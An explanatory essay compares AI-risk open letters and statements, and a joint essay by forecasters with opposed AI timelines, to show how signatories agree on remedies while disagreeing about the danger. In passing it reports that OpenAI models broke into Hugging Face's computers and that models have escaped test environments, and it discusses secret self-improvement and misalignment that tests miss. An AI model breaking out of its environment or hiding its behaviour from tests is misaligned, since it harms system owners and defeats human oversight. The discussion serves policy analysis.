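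The pause letter has the longest list of remedies. Its signatories asked for a halt, with a government moratorium if companies refused, and for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, audits, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. Supporters of a pause, regulation or a technical fix could all find their preferred remedy in it. They could also choose among dangers ranging from propaganda to the loss of control of civilisation.

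In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said that signatories did not all agree with the letter completely, and told readers who still considered human-level AI to be hype "That's OK". Its staff had written the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and the other signatories first learned of it when asked to sign. The institute suggested that a limit on computing power could define "more powerful than GPT-4", and conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months.

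Even the number of signatures is uncertain. The institute's 5 May 2023 copy of the letter shows 27,565, while Struckman and Kupiec wrote that same spring that more than 50,000 people had signed. The institute admitted that some early names were false.

The extinction statement is one sentence long and proposes no policy. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison gives little guidance on remedies, because governments fight pandemics with vaccines and disease monitoring but limit nuclear weapons with treaties, inspections and deterrence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei among the signatories, although none of Meta's leaders signed. Bengio, Russell and Barto signed both this statement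 and the pause letter.

The Center for AI Safety wanted its *Statement on AI Risk* to make the danger easier to talk about, not to settle the response. The statement explains that the organisers hoped to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, meaning that people would know that others were worried and that those others knew about one another. A list of demands would have reduced the number of signatures without helping to create that knowledge.

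The superintelligence statement is almost the reverse, because it proposes a remedy without giving a diagnosis. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered its launch on 22 October. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and they ranged from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

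The reasons given in the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), differ just as widely. It quotes Russell on the chance of human extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates people, grooms children and earns fortunes from advertising. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called building superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous.

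Signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The wording allows both readings because the prohibition would last until researchers prove superintelligence safe, so a signatory could be supporting a five-year delay or a permanent ban, depending on when, if ever, they expect that proof.

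In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarised this by saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But at least 31% supported neither the status quo nor waiting for scientific agreement, so the poll doesn't show that they wanted a prohibition.

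### A request to prepare

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's computers. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It does not call for an immediate slowdown or mention extinction.

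Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects statements from signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a deadly race and must coordinate to slow down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping and promised to fight any attempt to pause forever.

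Many of the letter's signatories were not demanding a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the letter "notably careful and slightly vague".

The signatories were also a small share of each company's workforce. By one count on the day of publication, they included 546 people from Anthropic (9.8% of its employees, based on LinkedIn numbers), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and its laboratory DeepMind (1.9%). The other employees may have disagreed, worried about their jobs, or never heard of the letter before it appeared. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff.

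Nate Soares criticised the letter clause by clause. He argued that "emerging risks" could refer to today's models escaping from test environments, or to future machines replacing humanity. In his view, readers would think of the milder danger while many signatories had the worse one in mind. He also complained that the organisers had opened with AI's potential to create a better future. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of collapse was 2–20% or 90%, the authorities would close it immediately.

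Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger, but thought its ambiguity was deliberate and correct. He thought the organisers could not have said more without losing signatures. He and Soares disagree about what a letter is for. Soares wants readers to learn how dangerous the signatories think AI is, and a vague text hides that. Mowshowitz wants governments to start building something, and a long list of signatures is more useful for that purpose than a precise account of what the signatories believe.

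### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

A joint essay from November 2025 gives a fuller account of an agreement between people with very different forecasts for AI. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" the same month. They expect AI to transform the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

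The two groups met through Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who wrote the first draft of Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none, though they still disagreed about the longer term. The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

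| | "AI 2027" | "AI as Normal Technology" |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI within ten years | More likely than not | Not expected |
| What limits progress | Mainly the ability of AI to do AI research | Feedback from the real world, and slow adoption |
| AI that improves itself | Probably an explosion in capability | External bottlenecks will prevent superintelligence |
| Controls that work without alignment | Enough for weaker systems, but likely to fail for strong AGI | Will help to manage AI's effects |

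Despite this, all five agreed that companies should have to disclose their safety measures and that independent auditors should test models during and after training. They wanted governments to strengthen protection for whistleblowers and build enough expertise to follow the industry. They opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also opposed rapid self-improvement in secret, and wanted governments to watch for it.

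They agree on part of the diagnosis as well as on remedies. They all think that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will remain misaligned on the present path, and that tests will often miss the misalignment. They also agree that if strong AGI arrives within ten years, its effects will not be normal at all.

They disagree most about how likely that "if" is. Suppose, with invented figures, that both groups put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if strong AGI arrives within a decade, but one gives its arrival a 60% chance and the other 3%. Their overall estimates would be 18% and 0.9%. A survey of overall risk alone would show a twentyfold disagreement and miss the 30% they share. Their estimates of the risk if strong AGI arrives would better predict whether they would agree on emergency plans for it.

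The list also omits a pause, a licensing system and any limit on the size or capability of models. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has since worked out a cap on the risk that companies may run, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not endorse such a cap by signing the essay. The five also did not agree on what a government should do if it discovered a secret intelligence explosion. The "AI 2027" group would have reason to want it stopped, while Narayanan and Kapoor would have reason to expect it to run into bottlenecks.

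### Incompletely theorized agreement

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of arrangement an *incompletely theorized agreement*. People agree on a particular outcome and leave open the deeper reasons for it. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species because it is useful to humans, another because she thinks God created it, and a third for the animals' own sake. They can pass a law protecting it without settling who is right. Judges with different philosophies often agree on a verdict in the same way.

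Sunstein thought such agreements let people live together without forcing anyone to give up a fundamental belief. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. They proposed that people worried about present harms and people worried about long-term catastrophe set aside their disagreement and cooperate on policies both want.

Sunstein also described another kind of agreement, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about particular cases. Nearly everyone supports free speech, for example, but people disagree about whether it protects hate speech. Much of the apparent agreement on AI is of this kind. "Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe" is closer to a principle than to a particular outcome, and Russell and the writer in Asia Times had already interpreted it differently. "Protect whistleblowers" is close to a particular outcome, because lawmakers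 know what such a law looks like.

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper by Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), also stays at the level of principles. It argues that humanity will benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives as they come to live alongside it, and rival powers keep the world stable enough to make that possible. Yuan (2026), in a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai under the same title, highlights the paper's claim that the United States and China share an interest in keeping their capacity for self-determination.

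Both governments could accept that claim and draw opposite conclusions. An American official may think self-determination requires staying ahead of China, while a Chinese official may think it requires catching up with the United States. Even so, the shared interest helps in negotiations because it gives each government a reason to believe the other might keep a deal.

Other meetings have found common ground by avoiding the most contested questions. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that at a January meeting, members of Congress and experts from research institutions and industry broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous AI could threaten the economy, national security and global stability. Timelines were uncertain and participants had no settled concept of AGI, but their broad agreement allowed them to discuss preparations without agreeing on a timeline.

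### Details, costs and enforcement

Agreement is easiest when a measure has small downsides. Suppose a measure is certain to happen and removes a fifth of the risk. In the formula for comparing remedies, its value is 20 × *p0* − *c*, where *p0* is the risk without it, written as a fraction. Suppose also that there are 100 signatories in four groups of 25, who put the risk at 1%, 4%, 10% and 30% respectively.

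| Cost of the measure (*c*) | Lowest risk at which it is worthwhile | Signatories in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 0.5% | 100 |
| 1 unit | 5% | 50 |
| 3 units | 15% | 25 |

Risk estimates don't predict support at a cost of 0.1 units, because everyone is in favour, but they predict it perfectly at a cost of 1 unit. A researcher who studied only measures that require little, such as a request to develop tools, could conclude that the diagnosis doesn't matter. The same people might split by diagnosis as soon as a bill required a company to give up something valuable.

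A measure with other benefits can keep its supporters longer. If audits also uncover fraud and biased hiring software, and everyone values this at 1 unit, all 100 people would support them at a cost of 1 unit. Narayanan and Kapoor can back transparency for this reason, since it helps with ordinary harms whether or not strong AGI is near. But people who support audits for different reasons may want different audits. Someone who fears a loss of control wants auditors to test unreleased models for dangerous abilities, while someone who fears biased hiring software wants them to test products employers already use. If the law pays for only 1,000 hours of an auditor's time, one of them will get less than they expected.

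Enforcement can make officials take a side in a dispute that signatories left open. A regulator can check whether a company has published its safety plan without deciding how dangerous AI is. But a regulator that blocks a model for posing an unreasonable risk has to estimate that risk and decide how much is too much. California's legislation fits this distinction. SB 53 kept the disclosure duties from SB 1047 but dropped the duty to hold back a dangerous model. That is only one case, though, and the companies' lobbying could explain it just as well.

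RAND has run exercises in which participants face this sort of decision. In one scenario in *Infinite Potential*, China begins an ambitious AI programme, and a leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for direct government support. Participants emphasised that the government needs the capacity to understand such developments at home and abroad, which the joint essay also lists. They also found that they had to judge whether the technical claims were true. Officials can start building government expertise before they settle that question, but without an answer it is much harder to decide whether to support the company or what to demand in return.

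Some supporters of "Pacing the Frontier" signed because they want a slowdown, others because they want the option of one but hope never to use it. If governments build the tools they asked for, the supporters would need to agree on a trigger for using them. A low trigger, such as the first model that can do most AI research by itself, would suit Gao better than the colleague who opposed stopping. By September, Amodei and other company leaders were already using "pacing" to mean different policies.

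An agreement can also help settle the dispute behind it. Transparency and government monitoring would show how much AI speeds up AI research, which is one of the main disagreements in the joint essay. The five people who wrote it are also working on measurements that would reveal early which of their two futures is arriving. If these work, some of the five may change their forecasts, and with them the remedies they support. Better forecasts would do less to settle the differences between signatories of the superintelligence statement such as Russell and Gordon-Levitt. A proof that superintelligence was controllable would answer Russell's stated concern, but companies could still use a controllable system to imitate people and sell advertising.
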